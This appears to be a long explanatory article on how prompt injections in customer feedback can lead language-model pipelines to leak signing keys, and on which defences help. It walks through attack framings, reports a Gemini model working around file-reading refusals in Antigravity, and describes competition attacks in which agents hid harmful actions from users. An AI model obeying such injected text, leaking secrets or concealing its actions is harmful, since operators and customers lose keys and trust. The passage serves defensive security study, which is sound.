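# How prompt injection in user feedback can expose private signing keys, and how to prevent it

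## Feedback systems, language models and signing keys

Prompt injection is an attack on software that passes text to a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that generates text in response to text. The attacker puts instructions in the text, and the model follows them as if they came from the people who built the software. Feedback forms, support inboxes and bug trackers are vulnerable because they accept text from anyone, and many of the companies and teams that run them now use a model to process it. The harm depends on what the model can access. A private signing key is among the worst things to expose because a company uses it to mark licences, software updates or login tokens as genuine, and anyone who copies the key can make forgeries that pass as genuine.

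### From the form to the ticket

A feedback pipeline receives customer messages, such as a report that the app crashes, through a web form or an email address. The service stores each message, perhaps with the customer's account number and software version, and puts it in a queue. The pipeline then sorts messages by topic, urgency and who should deal with them. The result is a ticket (a record in a tracking system that staff work through), a reply to the customer, or both.

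Sorting is the most laborious part of handling user feedback. Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *From Online User Feedback to Requirements*, attribute the difficulty to volume and noise. They tested five small open-source models on sorting feedback and on drafting a software specification from it. Most of the individual decisions are easy, but there are thousands of them. For example, *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) classifies a review complaining of a crash when the user saves a form as a bug report, and a review asking for automatic saving as a feature request.

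Older machine-learning classifiers could also sort such messages, but people first had to label a very large number of examples by hand. A language model needs only a few dozen, according to *Ticket routing*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A language model can also summarise a long complaint for staff and reply to the customer, which a classifier cannot do.

The *analysis step* is the point in the service where a language model processes a submission and produces a summary, label, score, reply or action. It is often a small piece of code. For ticket sorting, Anthropic recommends its fastest and cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, because the requests are simple and numerous. The model that handles strangers' text may therefore well be the smallest one the operator uses.

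### What the model receives

A model's *context* is all the text it receives for one response. In an analysis step, the context starts with the operator's instructions, which developers usually call the system prompt. These cover what the service is for, which labels exist and what tone to take. The customer's message follows. The context may also include documents that the service has looked up, such as a help page or the customer's earlier tickets.

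Some analysis steps also give the model *tools*, which are functions that the surrounding program makes available, such as searching the order database or sending an email. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next round. A system that repeats this cycle in pursuit of a goal is an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives inputs, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or other agents. Many analysis steps are not agents because they only take in one ticket and return one set of results.

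In either design, someone has to combine the operator's words with the customer's. In the sample code in Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a short function inserts the ticket's text between a pair of tags in the middle of the operator's instructions and sends the result as one string. A shorter template in Anthropic's *Build AI support agents with a more human touch* consists of a sentence asking for a classification, a slot for the list of categories, and a slot for the ticket.

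The model receives the developer's sentences and the stranger's sentences in the same form, as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next. The tags are part of that sequence, so they don't form the barrier a programmer might expect. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that there is neither data nor instruction inside the model, only a next token to predict.

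Chat models have markers that separate the operator's turn from the user's, and developers train the models to give the operator's turn priority. This training helps, but the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that no other part of the system enforces. David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

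### How the attack got its name

According to *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), the company Preamble was the first to find prompt injection. Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection", and disclosed it publicly later that year. The flaw drew wider attention that September, when Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the task and output a taunt, and the model did so. It output the taunt again even after Goodside added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks and that the model must keep translating.

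On 12 September, a day after the first of these posts, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", which is still used, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Of these early experiments, his is the closest to stealing a key. He set up a translation prompt and supplied a sentence that asked for a copy of the full prompt. The model returned the operator's instruction word for word where the Spanish translation should have been. This showed, within a day of the first public examples, that a model could reveal text from its context through an output meant for something else.

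Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, a visitor can type a fragment of command language and get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as a command. Willison hoped for a similar model interface, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate inputs, but injections placed in the data input still worked. Four days after coining the term, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had no reliable fix. By April 2023 he thought a true equivalent of the parameterised query would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build with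 the current design of language models. David C reached much the same view more than two years later and warns security staff against the SQL comparison because it leads them to expect a fix.

### Direct and indirect injection

In the 2022 experiments, the attacker was also the model's user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who never interacts with the model directly, but leaves instructions in material that it will later process for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a code library. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this attack against Bing's chat feature, which ran on GPT-4, against code-completion engines, and against their own test applications. They compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program. Willison credits them with the term *indirect prompt injection*.

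NIST calls a prompt injection direct when the attacker is the model's primary user, and indirect when the attacker is a third party who controls some of the material the model takes in. In an indirect injection, the primary user is often the victim.

A hostile message typed into a feedback form is an indirect injection, even though the attacker writes the words that reach the model, because the submitter does not run the model. The operator chose it, wrote its instructions, decides what else goes into its context, and uses the results. The submitter may not know that a model is involved. David C gives a similar example of indirect injection, in which a recruiter's system scores CVs with a language model and a candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. Greshake and colleagues call delivery "active" when the attacker sends text straight to a place where a model will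 process it automatically, such as an email to a spam filter or an automated assistant.

The distinction between direct and indirect injection is not always clear. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, classifies an attack on a customer-support chatbot as direct injection, which makes sense because the customer converses with the model. A feedback service that answers every message automatically comes fairly close to that, since an attacker could submit many messages and study the replies. The case is still indirect because the model processes the operator's data on the operator's behalf, however quickly it replies.

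The distinction matters in practice because software often gives "the user" more trust than any anonymous submitter should have. In September 2025 Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude fetch web pages. As a precaution, the tool opens only addresses that already appear in the conversation, including those in the user's messages. Willison objected that many vulnerable applications paste outsiders' text into those messages. An address in a hostile ticket would then count as one the user had supplied.

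Submitted text may also reach a second model. Support emails that arrive in Zendesk, a customer-service system, often turn automatically into tickets in Jira, a tracker that programmers use. If a programmer later asks a coding assistant to look into the ticket, the stranger's words enter the context of the assistant's model, which may be able to open the company's source code.

### Signing and verifying

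A program *signs* data by computing a short string of bytes, called a digital signature, from the data and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can *verify* the signature, which means checking whether it fits the data. The check fails if even one character of the data changes. The public key doesn't help anyone make a signature, and there is no known practical way to derive the private key from it.

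A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed the data and that the data has not changed since. It identifies the signer only if nobody but the rightful owner has the key, and the check cannot test whether that is true.

A private signing key differs from a password or an API key (a password that one program presents to another) because a thief can use it without contacting a server. To use a stolen password, the thief must present it to a server that somebody else controls. The server can log the attempt, limit it, ask for a second proof of identity, or refuse. Once the owner changes the password, the stolen copy stops working, although the thief may already have used it to get at data. With a stolen signing key, the thief can sign as often as they like on a laptop with no network connection, leaving no trace at the company that owns the key. The forged signatures pass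 verification because they are mathematically valid. Replacing the key doesn't fix this immediately, because every copy of the software that verifies signatures still accepts the old key until somebody updates it.

Some systems sign with a single shared secret. The most common scheme is HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), which many web login tokens use. The server computes a tag from the token's contents and the secret. When a visitor later presents the token, the server computes the tag again and compares the two. Because the same secret both creates and checks tags, a service that only needs to check whether a customer has logged in can also forge a login for any customer. From here on, "signing key" means the private half of a key pair, except where the text names a shared-secret scheme.

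### A licence key in the prompt

A hypothetical company sells a desktop program. It gives each customer a licence file containing a name, an edition, an expiry date and a signature, which the company makes with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. The program has the public key built in and uses it to verify the licence on the customer's machine at every start, so the program works on computers that never go online.

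The company also has a feedback form. For each submission, its analysis step returns four things:

- a summary of the message, for the support staff;
- one of five labels: bug report, feature request, billing question, complaint or other;
- an urgency score from 1 to 10;
- an automatic reply, which goes to the submitter by email.

The submitter can also open a status page that shows the ticket's label and score. The model has no tools and no network access.

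One developer wanted replies to include the current version number and the correct download address. Both were in the service's configuration, so the developer pasted the entire configuration into the operator's instructions. The configuration included the private key because the service also reissues lost licences. The key is now in the model's context every time the analysis step runs, whatever the ticket is about. An Ed25519 private key is 32 bytes, or 64 characters in hexadecimal, which is shorter than most sentences. Models can also gain access to keys in less obvious ways.

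Rehberger argues against relying on an instruction that tells the model never to reveal the configuration, because the system prompt lies within the same trust boundary as the user's input. His first recommendation for confidentiality is to keep sensitive data out of the system prompt. NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. Those were direct attacks on models older than today's, so the figure is not an estimate for this company's form. Ordinary testing will not expose the mistake, because honest tickets contain nothing that would make the model include the configuration in a reply.

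## How a signing key comes within the model's reach

At the licence company, anyone who submits a ticket gets a reply from a model whose context contains the signing key. Other designs keep the key out of the context, either in a file that the model's tools can open or behind a service that signs on request. What an attacker can do with a ticket depends on how directly the model can reach the key, and on what the attacker can control and observe.

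### The threat model

The attacker is someone who fills in the form. They control the text of their submissions and can submit as often as the form allows, but they do not control the operator's instructions, the code around the model, other customers' tickets or the network.

The attacker sees what any customer sees, which at the licence company means the automatic reply and the status page.

The operator should assume the attacker knows roughly how the service works, or will find out. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that attackers can almost certainly work out many of the restrictions in a system prompt by sending messages and observing the results, even if they never see the exact wording. In a demonstration described in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, a customer-service agent even disclosed its data sources in response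 to emailed queries. The attacker can also use the public key in the licence company's program to check whether a string they have obtained is the real private key.

The operator has to protect both the key and the ability to use it. A customer's computer accepts a forged licence whether the attacker signed it with a stolen key or tricked the company's server into signing it. Key theft is worse, because the attacker can then keep signing indefinitely.

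The operator trusts its own staff, its servers, and the code that calls the model. It should not trust the model's output in the same way, because the output depends partly on text the attacker wrote. The surrounding code has to treat that output as something the attacker may have chosen. Most operators also trust the company that runs the model, because they have to send it their prompts, but this is less safe than it looks.

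### Four levels of reach

A key is *in context* when it is part of the text the model receives, as at the licence company. The attacker then only needs to get the model to include the key, whole or in pieces, in output the attacker can see. The model needs no tools or network access for this. File permissions and firewalls don't help, because the operator's own software has already given the model the key.

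A key is *readable* when it is outside the context but the model can use a tool to fetch it from a file, an environment variable or a database. Suppose the company removes the configuration from the prompt but gives the model a tool for opening log files to investigate crash reports. The configuration file is on the same disk, and the tool accepts any file name. An injection now has to get the model to open the configuration file, which brings the key into the context, and then to output the key. The extra step makes the attack harder and gives the operator another place to block it. The key also no longer enters the context when the model handles honest tickets.

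A tool can open files that its purpose does not require. Google's coding assistant Antigravity refuses by default to open files that a project has excluded from version control, which commonly include the file that holds the project's passwords. In a demonstration that Willison describes, two of Antigravity's file-reading functions refused to open such a file, and the Gemini model inside Antigravity worked around the refusal. A dependable limit has to apply to the file itself. For instance, the tools can run under an account that the operating system does not allow to open the file.

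A key is *usable* when the model can have data signed but neither the model nor its tools can read the key. The licence company could move its key to a separate signing service and give the model a tool that reissues lost licences. The service returns only signed licences, so an injection cannot extract the key. But it can still cause signing misuse. If the injection gets the model to request an enterprise licence in the attacker's name, the service signs it and the licence passes verification like any other. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about API keys in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, acknowledging that an agent without any secret can still carry out a destructive operation if it has the authority. They work for Corvic AI, which has its own product for keeping credentials away from models.

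The damage at this level depends on what the service will sign. If it only reissues licences that match a recorded purchase and only sends them to the buyer's registered address, the attacker gains little. If it signs any bytes it receives, the attacker can do nearly everything they could do with the key itself, for as long as they have access. Each forgery still requires a request, which the service can log, and the operator can stop the misuse by disconnecting the tool.

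A key is *out of reach* when no combination of tools, credentials and services leads from the model to the key. For example, the model behind the company's form might only label and summarise tickets, while a separate system with its own accounts issues licences. An injection could still falsify a label, raise an urgency score or put a misleading sentence in a reply, but no wording would let it obtain the key. Willison quotes Anthropic's argument about its own products that nobody can extract credentials from the sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, if the credentials never enter it.

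The operator has to check whether each model that processes the ticket has a route to the key. The model that handles the feedback form may have none, but the ticket may later pass to a programmer's coding assistant on a computer where the key is readable. Access to a password for the store that holds the key also counts as a route.

### How keys get there

Developers usually expose a signing key to a language model unintentionally, by sharing it along with something else. The licence company's developer, for example, needed only two lines of the configuration but pasted all of it. Kenney and colleagues list several other places where a secret can enter the model's context, including prompt templates, source files, tool definitions and the settings of MCP servers (programs that connect models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol).

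Sometimes a developer deliberately puts a credential in the operator's instructions because the model needs it to operate a tool. In one of OWASP's attack scenarios, a system prompt containing such credentials leaks, and the attacker uses them for other purposes. The same thing can happen with a shared signing secret. For example, if an outside service accepts only requests with a valid HMAC tag, a developer might give the model the secret so that it can write and run a few lines of code to compute the tag. A fixed function could compute the tag without showing the model the secret.

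Retrieved documents are harder to keep track of. A system that looks up help pages will search whatever folders the staff connect to it. If an engineer once wrote an internal page on reissuing licences and included the key in an example, a ticket about a lost licence is the kind that would bring up that page. Customers also paste secrets into tickets, and the system may retrieve an old ticket to help answer a new one.

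Stray secrets are common, at least in public code. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for them, counted about 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024. It found at least one in 4.61 per cent of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned. Kenney and colleagues cite these figures but note that they come from a vendor and do not show how many of the secrets still worked. The figures don't cover private wikis or ticket archives.

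Error messages and logs can also contain keys. A program that fails to load a key may print the value it could not interpret, and some servers write their whole configuration to a log when they start. The key enters the model's context if a tool returns the error message or if the service attaches recent log lines to each crash report. A developer may attach log lines to help diagnose crashes without thinking of them as secret.

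Many services keep their secrets in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system makes available to a running program. A program normally passes a copy of its variables to any program it starts. If the licence service keeps the signing key in a variable and starts the analysis step, that step receives the key, and so does every command its tools run, even though none of them needs it. Any tool that can run a command can then read the key. Programs on cloud servers can often also request temporary credentials from an internal address, and those credentials may give access to the store where the company keeps its keys.

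In August 2026, Willison posted a list of precautions that included not exposing home directories, SSH keys or cloud credentials to the environment where a coding agent runs. An SSH key is a private signing key. When a programmer uses it to log in to a server, their computer proves its identity by signing data with the key.

Keys can also pass from one run to another. Some systems save notes from each run and load them into later ones, and others process several tickets in a single context to save money. If a staff member pastes the key into a test on Monday and the system saves it as a note, the key may be in the context when a stranger's ticket arrives on Thursday. According to Kenney and colleagues, MCP01, the first entry in OWASP's separate list of MCP risks, includes secrets that remain in a model's memory or in protocol logs, where an attacker can recover them through later prompts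 or by inspecting the logs.

### Why "do not reveal this" is not an access control

OWASP advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials and database connection strings out of it. A developer who finds a key in the prompt and adds a sentence telling the model to keep it secret is still relying on the prompt for security. OWASP considers the underlying fault to be storing sensitive data where it does not belong, or letting the model decide what a user is allowed to do, rather than the leak itself. A separate OWASP entry, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, covers the exposure of confidential data in general, including personal and financial details, through the model or the application around it. The licence company's prompt is an example of both problems.

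File permissions are one kind of access control. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the account it runs under has permission. If it doesn't, the request fails and the program never receives the contents, whatever a customer writes in a ticket.

A sentence in the prompt telling the model not to reveal the key does not reliably protect it. The sentence is part of the same token sequence as the attacker's text, and both affect what the model outputs. The model also already has the key, so the sentence can influence only what happens next. The word "reveal" is also vague, since a model might refuse to output the key but still give away facts that narrow down what it could be.

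OWASP says that privilege checks must be deterministic and auditable, so that the same request always gets the same decision and somebody can later confirm why. Language models do not currently meet that standard. OWASP adds that even training a model not to disclose its prompt does not guarantee that it never will. An instruction not to reveal the key is easy to include and may deter casual curiosity, but the operator cannot rely on it to protect the key.

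### Leaks without an injection

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a credential into five stages: the secret enters the system, the system copies it, something triggers its disclosure or misuse, an attacker uses its privileges, and it keeps working elsewhere until someone revokes it. Prompt injection belongs to the third stage, so the system copies the secret even if no attacker ever visits the feedback form.

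If the licence company receives 200 tickets a day, it sends its signing key to the model's provider 200 times a day. Each request may also leave a copy in the company's request log, the conversation history, the monitoring tool, and, if the request fails, an error report. Kenney and colleagues observe that such systems are designed to store and retrieve text, not to keep it secret. Many people who would never be allowed to use the signing key may be able to search the logs. Removing the key from the prompt does not delete any of these copies.

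The provider may keep a copy too. Providers commonly store prompts for purposes such as safety checks, training and abuse monitoring, and keep them for anywhere from days to indefinitely, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Some offer zero data retention, which means they do not routinely store prompts or responses after processing them. The terms can vary by model. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that Anthropic required 30 days' retention from business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of its most capable models. It also reported that OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect misuse without retaining customers' data.

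Many requests also pass through a *router*, a service that offers models from many providers at a single address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router usually checks the customer's credential, chooses one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, and returns the response. The router handles the prompt and the response as plain text, so whoever operates it can copy a key from either.

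*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) summarises a study of 428 routers, 28 paid and 400 free. Seventeen of the free routers used an AWS key (a credential for Amazon's cloud service) that the researchers had planted. One router drained a cryptocurrency account after obtaining the researchers' Ethereum key. An Ethereum key is a private signing key, and anyone who has it can sign transactions that move the account's money. The account held less than $50, and the theft did not require prompt injection.

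### The Dragos experiment

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led a much larger test of what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. His team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained a one-time web address, a fake login and a working AWS key for an empty account, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the team put each secret in only one request to one provider. If anyone later used a secret, the team could tell which prompt it came from. The team also mapped about 2,000 request routes, hundreds of which included a system it could not identify.

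Dragos found signs that intruders had breached at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. At the worst-affected provider, the intruders took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October and tested some of them within hours. During a few short periods, they also copied every request that Dragos sent to that provider, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention. That setting restricts what a provider stores, but an intruder can copy a request as it arrives. Moore noted that one provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran, which suggests that the intruders were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems.

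The thieves used the planted keys for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's service. UA.News reports that they tested access to file storage and to AWS Secrets Manager and Parameter Store, two services where companies keep passwords and keys. A thief who finds a cloud credential in a prompt can therefore use it to reach a signing key, even if the signing key itself never appeared in a prompt.

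Dragos also found prompts leaking through a marketplace where resellers compete on price to handle requests. The resellers could store customers' prompts through ordinary logging, without breaking into anything. Moore traced the leaks by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watching which planted secrets someone later used. Some of the resellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried the planted logins one at a time.

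From July to October, one Chinese AI developer's systems opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Moore later told Reuters that the developer was MiniMax, in a report that The Standard carried as *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. He said this happened only when requests went to MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models. Weeks later, one secret link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

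MiniMax replied on 24 November that a security system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them, and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it had stopped this and deleted the stored addresses, and that in the requests it examined it had found no evidence that prompts or responses had reached third parties. The Standard notes the statement did not address the Feishu chat, or attempts to download private code mentioned in the test prompts. Atlas Cloud, a US company that resold MiniMax's models, stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to those models as exposed.

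OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some withdrawals were precautionary, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. OpenRouter said it had found no breach of its own systems and had notified customers who might be affected. By 1 December it had not named the three providers.

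An attempt to log in with a planted key is stronger evidence than an opened web address. To attempt the login, a person or their software must have obtained the key from the prompt and tried it, whereas an automatic scanner may have opened the address without anyone reading the prompt. Dragos also recorded large US providers fetching addresses. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations. Dividing the number of stolen keys by two million prompts would not give a customer's risk, because the thefts were concentrated at particular providers and times.

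The method also misses any thief who copies a secret without using it, which matters especially for signing keys. A thief has to contact Amazon to find out whether an AWS key works, and that contact alerted Dragos. Someone who copied the licence company's key from a prompt could test it offline against the public key without alerting anyone.

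## How submitted text redirects the model, and how often it works

The intruders in the Dragos experiment copied secrets from requests in transit, so they did not depend on the model's behaviour. An attacker who has only the feedback form succeeds only if the model treats part of a ticket as an instruction. Leading models now ignore most injections. The published success rate for a single model can be below 1 per cent or above 60 per cent, depending on how the testers count.

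### Why a model follows instructions in a ticket

Chat models use tags to mark the operator's turns, the user's turns, their own reasoning and the results of tools. The tags give each piece of text a *role*. Models learn in training to follow the user's text and to treat tool results as information. A web page that an agent fetches arrives as a tool result, so the model should not follow an instruction hidden in the page.

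*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) asks whether models actually use the tags to identify where text comes from. A model could resist an injection because it identifies the text as part of a web page, and so as data, or because the text resembles attacks from its training, such as a request for a password file. Identifying the source would protect the model however the injection was worded, but recognising familiar attacks gives little protection against unfamiliar ones.

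To find out which, Ye and colleagues built *role probes*. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and a role probe is a simple classifier that estimates the token's role from those numbers. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained the probe to identify the tag. Because the words were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only how a tag changes the model's internal state.

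In a short conversation about gardening with the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent with every tag removed and 85 per cent with the whole conversation inside user tags. In the latter case, the probe gave the same text only a 2 per cent probability of being the user's. The model internally represented text that sounded like reasoning in the same way as text tagged as reasoning, and when style and tags conflicted, the representation matched the style. The pattern held across four open models and 200 real conversations. Text written like a user's message scored 76 to 88 per cent as user text even inside tool tags.

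This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed command, which told an agent to upload a private file, and made 1,000 attempts with them. The success rate rose from 2 per cent in the group of attempts where the probe rated the command least like user text to 70 per cent in the group where it rated the command most like user text. Templates that just stated that the text came from the user made up 24 per cent of the templates but all of the top 5 per cent of scores.

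A further test shows that style causes the failure. Ye and colleagues added forged text that imitated the model's own reasoning to harmful requests in a chat, and 61 per cent of these attacks succeeded. When another model rewrote the forged text to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10 per cent. The probe results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it isn't yet clear whether the largest commercial models represent roles in the same way.

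Injected instructions are harder to recognize in a feedback ticket than in a web page. A fetched page has a tool tag around it, but a ticket pasted into the operator's instructions has no role tag of its own. Legitimate tickets are also full of requests, because customers write in to get something done, so a request is not suspicious in itself.

### The Framing Gap experiment

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested a situation close to the licence company's, in which a model told to protect a secret in its context processes a stranger's text. The model's task was to summarise a web page. Its context contained a fake session token and a policy against revealing the token to the user or sending it anywhere except one trusted host. The model could finish with a message or call a tool that posts data to a web address. The tool only recorded the call, so nothing left the machine.

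Each trial ran the model twice, once on a clean page and once on a poisoned page. Rahman and Kim counted a success only if the model kept the token in the clean run and leaked it in the poisoned run, to exclude cases where the model would have leaked it anyway. They ran 10 or 20 trials per attack on six models: OpenAI's gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, and four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

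The first tests used ten kinds of openly worded attack, including direct commands, hidden text, fake policy notices and encoded instructions. The attacks succeeded in 19.5 per cent of trials on Llama and 10 per cent on gpt-4o-mini, where every success came from one kind of attack. None of the 200 trials on gpt-4o succeeded, so a tester who ran only these attacks would have concluded that it was safe.

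Rahman and Kim then tried to get the same leak with different wording. Some pages presented the token as a routine part of the job, such as a checksum or a configuration value that the request had to include. Others gave the attacker's server a name that resembled the trusted host's. Two of the wordings extracted the token from gpt-4o in every trial. The average across all eight pages, including an unchanged baseline that never worked, was 40 per cent. On gpt-4o-mini the average was 62.5 per cent, although one page that always worked on gpt-4o never worked on the smaller model. Rewording raised the rate sharply on five of the six models. The sixth, Mistral, had already leaked the token in 26 per cent of the openly worded trials, and its rate barely changed.

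The confidentiality policy had little effect on the results, which suggests that the new wordings did not work by getting the model to disobey it. When Rahman and Kim deleted the policy, the openly worded attacks still failed every time, and the reworded ones succeeded in 38.1 per cent of trials, against 31.9 per cent with the policy in place. That 6-point gap is within the noise, since two runs of an identical set-up gave 31.9 and 40 per cent. With or without the policy, the model ignored a request to send a secret to a stranger, but it followed a request to fill in a field because that looked like part of the task. In follow-up tests on gpt-4o, wordings that called the token a credential never worked. Whether the model refused seems to have depended more on the vocabulary of the attacker's page than on the operator's rule.

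### Why the best of several attempts matters

Rahman and Kim also wrote five paraphrases of one of the two strongest attacks and ran each ten times on gpt-4o. The success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a mean of 52 per cent. An attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work. The chance that at least one succeeded was 82 per cent for two randomly chosen wordings, 96 per cent for three, and 100 per cent for four.

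Success rates of 100, 100, 60, 0 and 0 per cent for the five paraphrases would produce exactly this curve. One paraphrase chosen at random would succeed 52 per cent of the time. If the attacker tries two, both can fail only if neither is one of the two that always work. Three of the ten possible pairs fit that description, and they fail 40, 40 and 100 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of failure is 18 per cent. If the attacker tries three, only one of the ten possible sets lacks a paraphrase that always works. That set fails 40 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of failure is 4 per cent. Any four paraphrases include at least one that always works, so four attempts always succeed.

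The mean is therefore a poor measure of the operator's risk. If the licence company had tested its form with one of the two paraphrases that scored zero, it would have found nothing wrong, but an attacker who submitted three differently worded tickets would probably have obtained the key.

New ideas that worked were much harder to find than new wordings. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 pages around new pretexts, and none worked in 130 trials. When they put some of those pretexts into a page already known to work, a quarter of the trials succeeded. An attacker therefore gains most from copying a successful page, and once such a page is public, many attackers can use it.

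### Which defences held

Rahman and Kim tested the defences on a different agent, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without any defence, it leaked in 21.2 per cent of the reworded trials. With *channel separation*, where the page enters the model through an input marked as untrusted, it leaked in 38.8 per cent. With SecAlign, a version of the model trained to ignore injected instructions, it leaked in 32.5 per cent.

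Rahman and Kim ran each of these conditions once and decline to rank them because results vary between runs. That is cautious, since their two identical gpt-4o runs differed by only 8 points and channel separation did nearly 18 points worse than no defence. It is unsettled whether channel separation made the leaks worse, but it plainly did not stop them. Bad installation does not explain SecAlign's failure, because SecAlign blocked all 20 attempts at a standard injection of the kind it was built for, while the undefended model complied with all 20.

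Two other defences reduced leaks to zero. A destination allow-list, a fixed list of the only addresses to which a system may send data, blocked every attack because the attacker's server was not on it. The other defence, a planner/reader split, uses one model to decide on actions without receiving the page and another to summarise the page without having the secret. Utility was 90 per cent: nine of ten test summaries named the page's main subjects. Rahman and Kim mention one planner error in 100 trials but don't reconcile it with the zeros they report. Both results follow from the design and would be much the same with a model more susceptible to injection. The allow-list does not stop a key from leaking in an ordinary reply to the customer.

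The experiment has clear limits. The models are old (gpt-4o dates from 2024), the agent made only one decision per trial, there was only one fake secret, and the effort curve rests on five paraphrases of one attack. Rahman and Kim also tried several of the reworded pages on the ChatGPT product, using a secret they had put into the conversation themselves. It leaked in none of 48 valid trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4 per cent. The absence of leaks may be due to a newer model, a filter on web pages, a stricter system prompt or something else, and an outsider cannot tell which. The ChatGPT test most closely resembles the licence company's form, because the secret could escape only through the reply.

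### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger test of newer models, a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and US government AI institutes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

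These rates are successes divided by all attempts, including poorly made ones. Participants controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a code comment, and the agent then had one turn to respond. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final message hid this from the user. Because participants could see the whole conversation before the agent's turn and knew exactly which action they had to cause, Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

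An attacker who gets a signing key through the company's automatic reply has no reason to conceal the attack, because nobody else needs to read the reply. Without the concealment requirement, the rates are higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and the more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1 to 3 per cent.

The average also doesn't show how failures were spread across scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in every scenario. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary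 by the US institute that took part, suggests that organisations use such comparisons when they choose a model.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, depending on the model, but attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of near-identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore practise on their own model before sending anything to the form, and a limit on submissions does not prevent this.

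### What the developers' own tests count

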